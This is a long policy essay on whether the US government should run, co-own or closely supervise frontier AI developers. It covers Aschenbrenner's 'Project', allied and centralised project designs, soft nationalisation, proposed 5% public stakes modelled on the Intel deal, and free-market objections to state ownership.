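The claims about military power, theft and safety are empirical, although only theft is easy to investigate today. The conclusion that the state should run the project is a judgement that depends on who ought to hold such power and whether a government would handle it better than companies under strict rules.

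### From a military technology to a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the boldest military claims in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He says America would first need superintelligence for defence, for instance against drone swarms that could destroy its nuclear weapons before it fired them.

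The evidence is better for the weaker claim that AI is useful to armed forces and spies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. But finding weaknesses in networks does not make an arsenal obsolete. A country with superior AI would still have to build new weapons, and its rivals would keep their nuclear missiles in the meantime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as one of the difficult problems a national project would face.

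The claim about theft has stronger support. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copies the file has the model. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights from level one to level five. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a determined state takes level four or five. The companies may have improved since then, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that RAND also found that stopping well-resourced states may be impossible without government help.

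Government help with security is far less than government control, however. At the highest security levels, Belfield writes, staff would work in sealed, windowless rooms without personal phones, have their finances and sex lives vetted, and need permission to travel abroad. An American company is not allowed to exclude foreign citizens unless the government requires it to. A company that adopted all these measures alone would lose researchers to less strict competitors, so Belfield expects the companies to act only if the government compels and assists all of them. This is a good argument for a security law. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that the Energy Department and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years. He thinks the department could lend its expertise and supercomputers to several private companies while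 keeping each one's intellectual property safe. Aschenbrenner therefore goes too far when he suggests that the need for security is enough by itself to require a government project.

Aschenbrenner argues that a company may want to use part of its lead to make its models safe, but cannot do so while its competitors keep advancing. He imagines a week in which safety tests give ambiguous results, a three-month delay might resolve them, and new intelligence shows that China has stolen the model's weights. He doubts that regulators could make such decisions quickly enough.

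Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, distrusts regulation for another reason. His 2023 essay for Politico, republished by Portside as *There’s Only One Way To Control AI*, describes his laboratory's work on NeuralEye, a vision system trained to recognise faces. In 2014 a colleague showed it a photograph of his eight-year-old son, and it ranked the colleague's face as the third closest match among 14,000 stored faces, although Jennings could see no resemblance. Jennings had the code, the training data and the patents, but he still doesn't know how NeuralEye made the match. He concludes that laws requiring companies to explain their models are futile. The story is a good warning about AI, but it doesn't support state ownership, because a government would have understood NeuralEye no better.

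Competition can also make AI safer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rival companies have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers can judge safety. It is unclear whether these effects outweigh competition's pressure to hurry.

Even if all three empirical claims are true, supporters still have to show that the government should be in charge. Aschenbrenner argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, whereas the AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government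 project would be competent, but he considers startups a worse bet. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a reformed government against unreformed companies, when a security law and binding safety rules would change the companies too.

Sitaraman and Pascal complain that industry uses the same fear of China to argue for the opposite conclusion, that America should depend on its leading companies and avoid anything that might restrain them.

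### Who would own and command the models

The main versions of a state-run project differ over ownership, command and the treatment of companies that stay outside.

| Version | Who owns the models | Who commands | What happens to companies outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennings's commission (2023) | The government takes control of the most advanced ones | A commission of AI experts | Those with less advanced models apparently carry on |
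| Aschenbrenner's "The Project" (2024) | Perhaps a joint venture between companies and government | The government | The leading ones merge into it; others can pursue civilian uses later |
| Belfield's allied partnership (2024) | A partnership of governments and companies | The US government, after consulting the others | They join eventually, and may be unable to buy the best chips until they do |
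| US National Project, as Barnett and Scher describe it (2025) | The US government, or companies under its control | The US government, which also seeks control over AI development worldwide | The project tries to bring them in, by means that remain an open question |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's centralised project (2025) | The government, directly or in effect | Government leaders and an expert board with binding powers | They may lose the computing power they need to train frontier models |

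Jennings wanted the president to announce a national emergency plan within 100 days of the 2025 inauguration and set up a "Humane AI Commission". His model was the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran America's nuclear programme after 1946. OODA Loop, which opposes the idea, explains that in a version for AI, the government would own the infrastructure and private companies would operate it. Jennings also claimed that Roosevelt temporarily nationalised parts of General Motors and Kaiser's shipyards during the Second World War. Both companies did most of their war work under government contracts, which weakens the precedent.

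Jennings has since dropped the demand for ownership. According to Ufberg's June 2026 Fast Company article, *What AI nationalization could really look like*, he now wants something like the approval system for new medicines. Companies would keep their models and sell them, but would first have to convince a panel of experts that the most powerful ones were safe. In 2023 he complained that this kind of approval would hold back small companies. Limiting it to the most powerful models avoids most of that problem, and suggests that he wanted a veto over dangerous releases all along.

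Aschenbrenner doesn't expect literal nationalisation, though he doesn't rule it out. He imagines a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Civilian business would come later, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force before using the technology in the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner doesn't work out the details of the merger. If the government left the companies no alternative, their owners might keep their shares but would lose control of the business.

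The US National Project is partly a reconstruction of Aschenbrenner's idea by people who oppose it. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They drew on scenarios by Aschenbrenner and by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and they state the aim more bluntly than Aschenbrenner does: the government would race to build advanced AI and then use it to control AI development everywhere. They rate the risks of war, permanent authoritarian rule and losing control of the AI as high, but the risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists as low, because few people would have access to the models. They rate light regulation of private companies as high risk for loss of control and misuse, but medium for war and authoritarian rule. In these two researchers' judgement, a national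 project would therefore carry less risk of misuse than light regulation, but more risk of war and permanent authoritarian rule.

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. Her most important proposal is a board of technical experts with the power, granted by Congress, to approve or forbid the training of each new model. Technical staff could call an emergency pause, and anyone with a safety concern could have a representative argue the case anonymously. Teams would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever a dangerous ability appeared, and each time effective computing power (which takes better algorithms into account) grew by a set factor. At the time, OpenAI's own rules used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. For emergencies, she recommends copying CRITIC, a government alert system from 1959. In its first year,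 CRITIC cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

She also explains how a government could end private competition without buying anybody out. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. If the government used this power to claim the necessary computing capacity, nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. She acknowledges that experts disagree about whether this would be feasible, especially without Congress or the courts.

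Haydn Belfield's partnership would include allies such as Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, as well as the main chip and AI companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get tiered access to the technology. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending. The partnership would start with a pilot model, expand if that went well, and later absorb the remaining private and national projects. For a time, chip makers might sell their best products only to the partnership.

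Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race, and resistance to misuse. The national project comes first only on security, and the private one only on feasibility. He argues for including allies partly because America depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips, and allies could threaten to cut off these supplies if Washington shut them out.

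The allies' influence would be weaker once the partnership was running. The data centres would be in America, protected by American security agencies, so a country that left would lose access while America kept the models. That country would regain some influence only when the partnership needed the next generation of chips. Later work covers the rules of such coalitions in more detail. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty, and in a Forethought podcast two researchers discuss which voting arrangements might make a US-led coalition viable. One template they consider is Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, which would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure.

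### Expecting state control without wanting it

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction, but he also calls The Project the only sane option, so The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* is right that he "both calls for and expects" it. Other authors separate prediction from endorsement. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, yet they consider a national project unacceptably dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or desirable. Belfield thinks a fully state-run project is very unlikely and finds an allied one more attractive. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Sam Altman said early in 2026 that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, but that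 this didn't seem very likely.

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

Some people argue that a single project is coming anyway, so it's better to start early and design it well. Forethought agrees that this would make sense if centralisation were inevitable, but denies that it is. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, though not necessarily to one. Suppose a model costs $50 billion to train and the market for it is worth $120 billion. Two companies that split the market equally would earn $60 billion each, enough to cover the training cost. A government can also be heavily involved through contracts and partnerships, without merging companies.

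Events in 2026 fit parts of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI had hacked critical systems on its own. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release this year because of its hacking abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5, to any foreigner. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 30 June (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

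The government did this without owning a single share in Anthropic, which weakens the claim that only a central project could give it command over dangerous models. The Cairo Review expects such control to tighten by stages, a form of soft nationalisation, with a formal takeover only after a crisis. It lists four possible triggers:

- a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold;
- a major training run that officials discover too late;
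- military dependence on frontier models;
- a Chinese breakthrough or a similar shock.

Aschenbrenner could count the events of June as a success, because his general claim was only that the state would take the lead "one way or another". His more specific predictions are a better test. As of December 2026, the leading companies have not merged, their researchers have not moved to a secure site, and Congress has not provided trillions of dollars, though his forecast runs until 2028.

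Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, predicts another route to state control. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a government that keeps its own copy can run the model however it likes, whatever the developer later decides. If these open models have caught up with the best private ones, as Grogan claims, a central project would have little to protect, because hostile states could download equally capable models. But Schneier and Sanders estimate that open models are a few months behind, and Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war.

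### One project or several

Forethought's researchers think that merging the West's AGI efforts would probably do more harm than good, although they stress how uncertain they are. Pooling every company's chips might extend America's lead over China, which should make it easier to slow down for safety. But part of their concern is that China could respond by merging its own laboratories. Suppose America is 12 months ahead and pooling would bring it AGI six months sooner. The lead would grow to 18 months if China carried on as before, but shrink to ten if a merger saved China eight months.

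America might not gain the six months either, since a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China could also try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead. This would be a serious problem for Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board, which might have the legal power to forbid the next training run but would have to use it against a president who had promised to win the race.

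China might not respond in kind. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing has little need to take over its companies because it already has many ways to steer them, and a clumsy takeover could drive away the engineers it depends on. Chinese officials may come to see even private American laboratories as part of a national security programme, in which case a formal merger would provoke them less than Forethought fears. Still, Beijing could respond to an American project without a merger, by giving its best laboratory far more chips.

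Forethought also worries that a single project would remove the checks that competitors place on each other. Rival companies have the expertise to notice when one of them is hiding a dangerous model, and a commercial reason to say so. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which spreads the technology to everyone else. A single project would face neither pressure, and a small group inside it could more easily use the technology to seize power. Congress could legislate substitutes, such as a duty to let private companies sell access to the models. But a later government could repeal them, whereas companies in a competitive market have to keep selling to survive.

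The effect on theft is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a much more valuable target and might attract serious attacks earlier. Forethought expects a merger to be better at keeping models from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

The best reply to Forethought starts from a higher estimate of the danger from AI with the wrong goals. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind below 10%, which helps to explain why they worry more about concentrated power. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher will see each independent developer as adding to the risk that someone builds an AI nobody can control. If five companies are close to superintelligence, a pause works only if all five stop, whereas a single project can stop with one decision.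 On this view, even the project's bureaucracy is an advantage, because it slows development.

A single project may also be the only kind a government can protect properly. Intelligence agencies could vet Aschenbrenner's few hundred researchers much more closely than they could vet the staff of five companies. Forethought concedes that it might be possible to secure one project well enough but not several, and that regulation might fail to restrain a race between Western companies. If both were true, its case against centralisation would be much weaker.

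But the reply works only if the project is willing to stop. Barnett and Scher fear extinction far more than Forethought does but still reject a US National Project, because the government they describe is also racing. Ending the race between American companies achieves little if the government then uses all their chips to race China.

Forethought suggests two compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to the best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training any significantly more capable model. Requiring approval would give the government the main advantage of a single project, the power to stop everyone at once, without making it the only organisation that knows how to build the technology. Officials would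 still feel the pressure from China, but several companies would have the expertise to recognise a reckless approval and a reason to publicise it.

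## Minority stakes and closer supervision instead of a takeover

Some people in the AI industry and in government want the public to own a few percent of each large AI company. The public would share in the profits and officials would examine new models more closely, but the current managers would keep running the companies. Kalash, who has worked out the terms in most detail, thinks the companies need this bargain too. They want people to trust them with schools, courts and defence, but much of the public already worries about lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated wealth. Giving up a few shares may harm the companies less than a backlash that ends in punitive regulation or a forced break-up.

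The bargain combines two policies that a government could also adopt separately. The shares would bring in money, but most of the government's influence would have to come from supervision, because a 5% shareholder can rarely decide what a company does.

### OpenAI's wealth fund and the 5% offer

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a 13-page policy paper on 6 April 2026. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses, and AI companies would supply part of its starting capital. Citizens would receive dividends directly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Because of its mixed holdings, the fund would lose less in an AI crash than the one in the Sanders bill, which would own only AI companies. But OpenAI avoided committing itself. Altman called the paper a starting point, and the company's web page for it, *Industrial policy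 for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

Altman was more specific in private. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he had been pitching a government stake to administration officials well before Sanders published his plan. At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that the idea was for each leading AI company to give 5% of its equity to a public fund (summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Moon, 2026). It is unclear how firm this was. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a discussion, while other outlets wrote of an offer. A rule for every company would suit OpenAI, because otherwise only its owners would be giving anything up.

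Each citizen would receive little. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $62.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, the rate Sanders assumes for his own fund, every American would get about $9. Even a 5% stake in all the companies behind Sanders's $7 trillion estimate would pay only about $103 a person, a tenth of what he promises.

Trump took up the idea on 5 June. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, and "it would be a beautiful thing". Prospect reported that in the Oval Office that month he announced a meeting with AI executives about "giving back something to the public" and promised that the public would become very rich. He didn't say whether the government would pay for its shares, and the talks that Reuters described allowed for both purchases and gifts.

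Little has come of the talks in public. In early July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that the two sides had not raised the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the White House had released no details as of July. On 28 September, Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the leading AI companies. When the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

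As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the White House has announced a deal, and Trump has turned to Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. White House officials say his interest in a stake is serious, but he has not raised it with the company, and no size, structure or timetable has emerged, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, objects that Nvidia doesn't need government aid. Trump worries that a purchase could bring accusations of insider trading (Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026)).

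### Anthropic's threshold for a public fund

Anthropic's support for a sovereign wealth fund depends on how many jobs AI destroys. Its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, plans for three levels of disruption: unemployment of about 5%, unemployment of about 10%, and something without precedent (Anthropic, 2026). The American rate was then 4.3% (Fortune, 2026). The framework includes sovereign wealth funds only at the unprecedented level, together with basic income and other ways of sharing equity. Even at that level, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company is "less certain about the right answers". Anthropic's earlier list of ideas also kept such funds for fast-moving scenarios, and said the ideas were not necessarily the company's own positions.

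At the mildest level, Anthropic suggests AI company shares as one way to fund personal investment accounts. The federal government has begun to open these accounts for children at birth, and Anthropic wants to make them permanent and extend them, eventually to all working-age adults. It argues that they should start early because they take years to grow. If the shares were held in personal accounts, citizens would presumably own them directly and the government would gain neither votes nor income.

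The framework leaves open where those shares would come from. The companies could donate them, as OpenAI has suggested, or the government could buy them with taxpayers' money. This is the most important detail for the companies.

Anthropic is more definite about supervision. If unemployment reached about 10%, it would support rules and incentives that slow the replacement of workers, as long as they applied to every company.

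### What the government got from Intel

When Trump talks about AI stakes, he usually brings up Intel. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of aid it had awarded the chipmaker but not yet paid into 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company (Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*). That works out at $20.47 a share, the price also given in the newsletter *Wind of change*. The government also received warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later on set terms. Intel's filing described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

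The stake has done extremely well as an investment so far. It was worth $36 billion by April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. In June, with the shares at around $120, it was worth about $52 billion. Trump put it at about $60 billion in the TIME interview, which would need a share price of roughly $138. He had told Fortune in May that he "should have asked for more".

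The government's gain on Intel is a poor guide to what a stake in OpenAI would earn. Intel was struggling when the government bought its stake, and its shares rose almost sixfold in ten months. OpenAI would have to be worth more than $7 trillion to match that rise from its November valuation.

Congress had intended the grants to leave the holdings of Intel's existing owners undiluted, but converting the grants into government shares diluted them. Papers from a shareholder lawsuit suggest that Intel's directors felt they had little choice. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that the board's briefing materials included a Commerce Department lawyer's warning to Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The materials also included the line "rejection will have consequences" and advice to consider what a friendly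 administration could do for Intel, including with customers. The full meeting notes remain sealed at Intel's request and may show that the directors had other reasons to accept.

That makes it doubtful that any similar deal with an AI company could be called voluntary. Unlike Intel, OpenAI raised the idea of a stake itself. But Altman's version would include competitors that may not want to take part, and those competitors sell to the same government and need its export licences.

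The US Steel deal, also from 2025, mainly gave the government control, through a golden share. Most of the other deals involve money or easier credit in return for shares or warrants. Lithium Americas, for example, gave the Department of Energy warrants for 5% of the company in exchange for deferred loan payments, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The figure of 41 comes from the Cato Institute, which had counted roughly 20 companies in June. The administration acquired these stakes without asking Congress, and a Cato analyst expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate them in 2027.

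Unlike these deals, OpenAI's reported proposal includes no price. Kalash suspects the companies would be buying "political insurance". If so, the public would get its shares in exchange for weaker regulation, and the harm from that would be much harder to measure than a payment of $8.9 billion.

### Stakes in India, the Gulf and China

Other governments mostly acquire their stakes by financing AI companies early. India subsidises computing power for domestic developers, and Kalash cites reports that it may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. He thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that when public computing power helps to create a valuable company, the public can ask for part of the value. The Gulf states invest through their sovereign wealth funds, so the state is an owner from the start. Britain has partly copied this approach with a £500 million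 venture fund for domestic AI companies, launched in 2026.

A minority stake can give a government influence over a company, as it has in China. Government-backed venture funds have invested in Chinese AI companies for more than a decade, and the Congressional Research Service notes that their investments often come with rights over certain decisions. It also cites a study of companies that raised both state and private venture capital, in which 71% got the state money first. Private investors may have used the state's choices as a guide to which companies to back.

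American frontier companies, by contrast, have already raised enormous sums privately, so Washington can't ask for shares in return for initial funding. It would have to offer something else they need, such as chips, energy, contracts or permission to export, or put pressure on them.

### Soft nationalisation, two years on

In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers argued that the US government could achieve its aims without ownership. They were responding to Aschenbrenner's prediction of a single government-led project. They thought a full takeover would endanger America's technical lead and meet fierce legal and political resistance. In their view, the government mainly wants certain kinds of control, for instance over cyberweapons or China's access to the technology, and can get them through less drastic measures. They expected officials to add these measures one at a time as security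 worries grew, a process they called soft nationalisation.

Their list has 13 sets of policy levers in four groups:

- **Management:** inspections, government liaisons inside the companies, board seats, approval of executives, and joint projects.
- **Operations:** limits on training new models, on customers, on uses and on computing power.
- **Security:** vetting of staff, secrecy rules, cybersecurity standards, and containment of dangerous models.
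- **Finance:** shareholdings from a small stake up to a full purchase, and special taxes or caps on profits.

Each set runs from mild to severe. The customer limits, for example, start with a duty to name major clients and end with a government agency as the only distributor.

By that measure, 2026 was a busy year. The table matches some of the levers with events.

| Lever | What happened in 2026 | Could the company refuse? |
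|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Trump's order of 2 June asked developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release | Yes |
| Limits on customers | The Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No, but the restriction on Fable lasted less than three weeks |
| Outside audits | AI companies signed a White House accord in September | Yes |
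| Special levies | A January rule made a share of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China payable to the government | Only by giving up the sales |
| Choice of executives | Trump lobbied for Nvidia to take back its chief executive, Jensen Huang | Formally, yes |
| Small shareholding | OpenAI discussed a 5% stake | Yes, and no deal has followed |

Trump signed the June order a few weeks after backing out of signing another, reportedly stronger one. Under the June order, a company can decline the review. The September accord, which covers internal controls, outside audits and security, is also voluntary (CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

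The Commerce Department used an older export law to impose binding controls on Anthropic only ten days after Trump had asked companies to volunteer their models for review. When the department lifted the controls on Fable, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, concluded that American AI policy was "still a mess". The chip levy also works through export licences. Estimates put the government's cut at 15–20% of the sales it covers (Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*), so the government already receives income from Nvidia without owning a share.

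The 2024 researchers were right that Washington would use many tools before it considered a takeover. They have been less right, so far, that control would tighten step by step. Policy has looked more improvised than that. The strictest measure of the summer was gone within weeks, and the next big step was a voluntary accord. In the TIME interview, Trump repeated his opposition to regulation but also threatened companies with penalties "not going to be acceptable to them" if their AI agents broke into government systems.

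It's too early to judge the thesis, since the researchers' scenarios run from 2027 to 2035. It may also be too flexible to be proved wrong. It includes 13 sets of levers, so nearly anything a government does to an AI company counts as evidence for it. Some early readers complained that contracts and routine oversight are just ordinary government. A stronger objection, from another reader, is that the legal and economic obstacles to a takeover matter only while officials see AI as a more or less normal technology, and that a government that really feared superintelligence would find a way round them.

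### How a free stake could start to cost money

Lichtenberg calls a public stake in AI companies with heavy losses "a bailout in a blazer". OpenAI's internal documents reportedly project losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, including $14 billion in 2026. xAI lost $6.4 billion on operations in 2025, twice its revenue. Anthropic's finances looked stronger, and in June it was heading for its first profitable quarter.

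Whether it is fair to call the stake a bailout depends on how the government gets the shares. If it buys new ones, its money pays for the company's losses, and "bailout" is a reasonable description. If OpenAI donates them, the Treasury has no purchase price to lose, which is also true under the Sanders bill.

A donated stake could still become expensive later. Suppose the fund holds 5% of OpenAI and the company raises another $100 billion by selling new shares. The fund must then either invest $5 billion or let its percentage shrink. A smaller percentage would be worth just as much if the new shares sell at a fair price, but politicians who had promised the public 5% might prefer to pay. The Sanders bill avoids this choice by making companies top up the public's share for free.

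A crash would be a harder test of a public stake. If OpenAI lost four-fifths of its value, the public's $62.5 billion would fall to $12.5 billion, and the president would have to explain the $50 billion loss. A loan to the company might then look like a way to protect the taxpayer's investment. Such crashes are fairly common with new technologies. The Congressional Research Service lists canals, railways and the dot-com boom as cases in which heavy investment ended in a slump.

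The government would have a stronger reason for a rescue than its stake. Companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so a crash would hurt pensions and savings whether or not the government owned any shares. The government could also help by steering orders towards the companies it has invested in, which would support them without appearing as an item in the budget. Intel's board papers raised the possibility that the administration might help the company with customers.

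### Influence without votes

Supporters also say a small stake would give the government influence over the company, but this argument is weaker. A passive holding like the one in Intel gives the government no meaningful vote and no information that other shareholders lack. A 5% stake in OpenAI on those terms would not let the government delay the release of a dangerous model.

The president's influence over Nvidia and Intel more likely came from his power over licences, grants and contracts than from anything in company law. The government owned no part of Nvidia when its board reinstated Huang in November 2026, after Trump had intervened personally and senior officials had given assurances that his return posed no security risk. The government also put pressure on Intel before it acquired shares.

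A government could gain more control from a small stake by attaching rights to it, as China's funds do and as the US Steel golden share does. A veto over the release of certain models would benefit the public far more than the dividends would. But the president who held the veto could use it for other purposes, such as punishing a company whose chatbot gave answers he disliked. Kalash wants a design that would prevent such misuse.

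His passive stake would carry little or no voting power and no say over the models' output. He would keep it in a ring-fenced fund, with assets separate from the ordinary budget and from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would either have no board seats or fill them with independent trustees responsible only for the investment. General laws would set the rules on safety, liability and competition, and independent regulators and courts would enforce them against companies in the fund as they would against any others.

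Kalash answers the bailout charge by ruling out automatic rescue. A failing company would go through normal insolvency, with no guarantee of government orders to keep it alive. Where the state had provided money or computing power, it would negotiate protections in advance: warrants, a share of revenue, and a duty on the company to keep critical public services running. The agreement would also place essential model infrastructure and safety documents in escrow with a third party, who would release them if the company failed.

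The continuity and escrow terms are the best part of the plan because they make the promise not to rescue anyone easier to believe. Governments tend to save companies whose services they can't do without. If a hospital system could keep its AI running after the developer failed, the government could let the shareholders take their losses. Congress could still drop the promise whenever it wanted.

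Kalash gives up nearly all the influence that ownership might have brought. His fund could not slow a reckless company, choose its directors or ask it to treat its workers better. Those things would require legislation, which Congress could pass even if the public owned no shares. He also gives up most of the money. A stake of 1% to 5% would never pay for the dividends Sanders has in mind, although Kalash would add benefits in kind, such as cheap computing for universities and AI tools for hospitals.

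The government's existing deals don't meet Kalash's conditions. The Commerce Department, which negotiated the Intel stake, also decides which AI models and chips American companies may export. To create the fund he describes, Congress would have to take the shares away from the officials who now use them in bargaining.

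## The case against state ownership

Kalash believes that careful design could make a small public stake harmless. Opponents of state ownership doubt it, and they reject a 5% holding almost as firmly as a takeover. Most work for free-market research institutes, but they also include Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, and David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI. Some civil libertarians agree with them, despite having little else in common.

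Opponents who warn of central planning, weak competition and surveillance mostly assume that officials would control the companies, but a stake of any size can create a conflict of interest. Many opponents also consider the Sanders bill an unconstitutional taking of property, but that objection would largely disappear if the government paid the owners.

### Who decides what to try

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes state ownership because nobody knows in advance which AI methods and products will succeed. In a market, many companies try different things, customers choose among the results, and investors stop funding what fails. Thierer thinks a government that co-owned the companies would have to decide which of them deserved support, which technical approaches they should develop and which uses society should accept. He points out that a few years ago the public had never heard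 of some of today's leading AI companies. An official choosing national champions then would probably have missed them.

*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, makes the same point with examples from the early internet. In 1998 Fortune explained how Yahoo had won the search wars, and in 2007 the Guardian asked whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. A government that had bought a stake in either company would have had a reason to protect it from Google or Facebook.

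The argument works best when a failed experiment hurts only the people who paid for it. If a company worth $1 trillion released a model that caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1 trillion, and other people would bear the remaining $4 trillion. The share price therefore doesn't reflect the full danger, and investors may back a release that is a bad bet for everyone else. Customers can't correct this by switching to another company, because most of the victims would never have bought the product.

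Thierer prefers to handle such harms with rules that apply to everyone. But he also lists licensing and extensive review among the problems with nationalisation, and a government could impose both on a privately owned industry. Much of his argument is therefore against strict regulation, whoever owns the companies. His argument against state ownership is strongest when applied to a centralised project, which would replace several competing experiments with one. It barely applies to a non-voting 5% stake in every leading company, because the officials holding it would have no say in how the companies are run.

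### One owner in every boardroom

Officials who gain control of a company may use it for political ends. Thierer cites US Steel, where the Trump administration used its golden share to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The decision may well have been popular there, but the company's private owner bears the cost.

The American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* (2026) argues that once the government owned part of an AI company, politicians would face pressure to put more public money into it whether it was succeeding or failing. It also warns that businesses that buy AI might start to choose suppliers for their White House connections. The Forum's analysis of the Sanders bill adds that a company's private directors might vote with the government's directors for fear of retaliation, which would give the government more power than its half of the votes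 implies.

The think tank also raises the problem of common ownership, in which one investor owns shares in several competing companies. The more of an industry one investor owns, the less it gains when the companies compete. Suppose an AI company cuts its prices and wins customers, raising its yearly profit by $3 billion, while its main competitor loses $5 billion. The first company's private owners would benefit, but a public fund that owned half of both companies would gain $1.5 billion and lose $2.5 billion, so it would have reason to oppose the price cut.

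Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, already prohibits the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. The government would presumably send different people to each board, but they would all represent the same owner. Large index funds lawfully hold shares in most big companies that compete with one another, so the American Action Forum goes too far when it calls common ownership generally illegal. It has better grounds for doubting that the Sanders bill's ban on coordinating competitors would work. The public's directors would all have the same goals, so they might act alike without communicating, and it is hard to see how anyone would prove coordination in court.

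People who fear a race to build dangerous models might welcome an owner who dislikes competition, but an owner who dislikes racing for financial reasons will also dislike low prices and new competitors. This problem arises mostly when the owner has votes or board seats. If the government held a passive 5% of every company, the managers would still work for private owners who wanted to win.

### When the regulator owns shares

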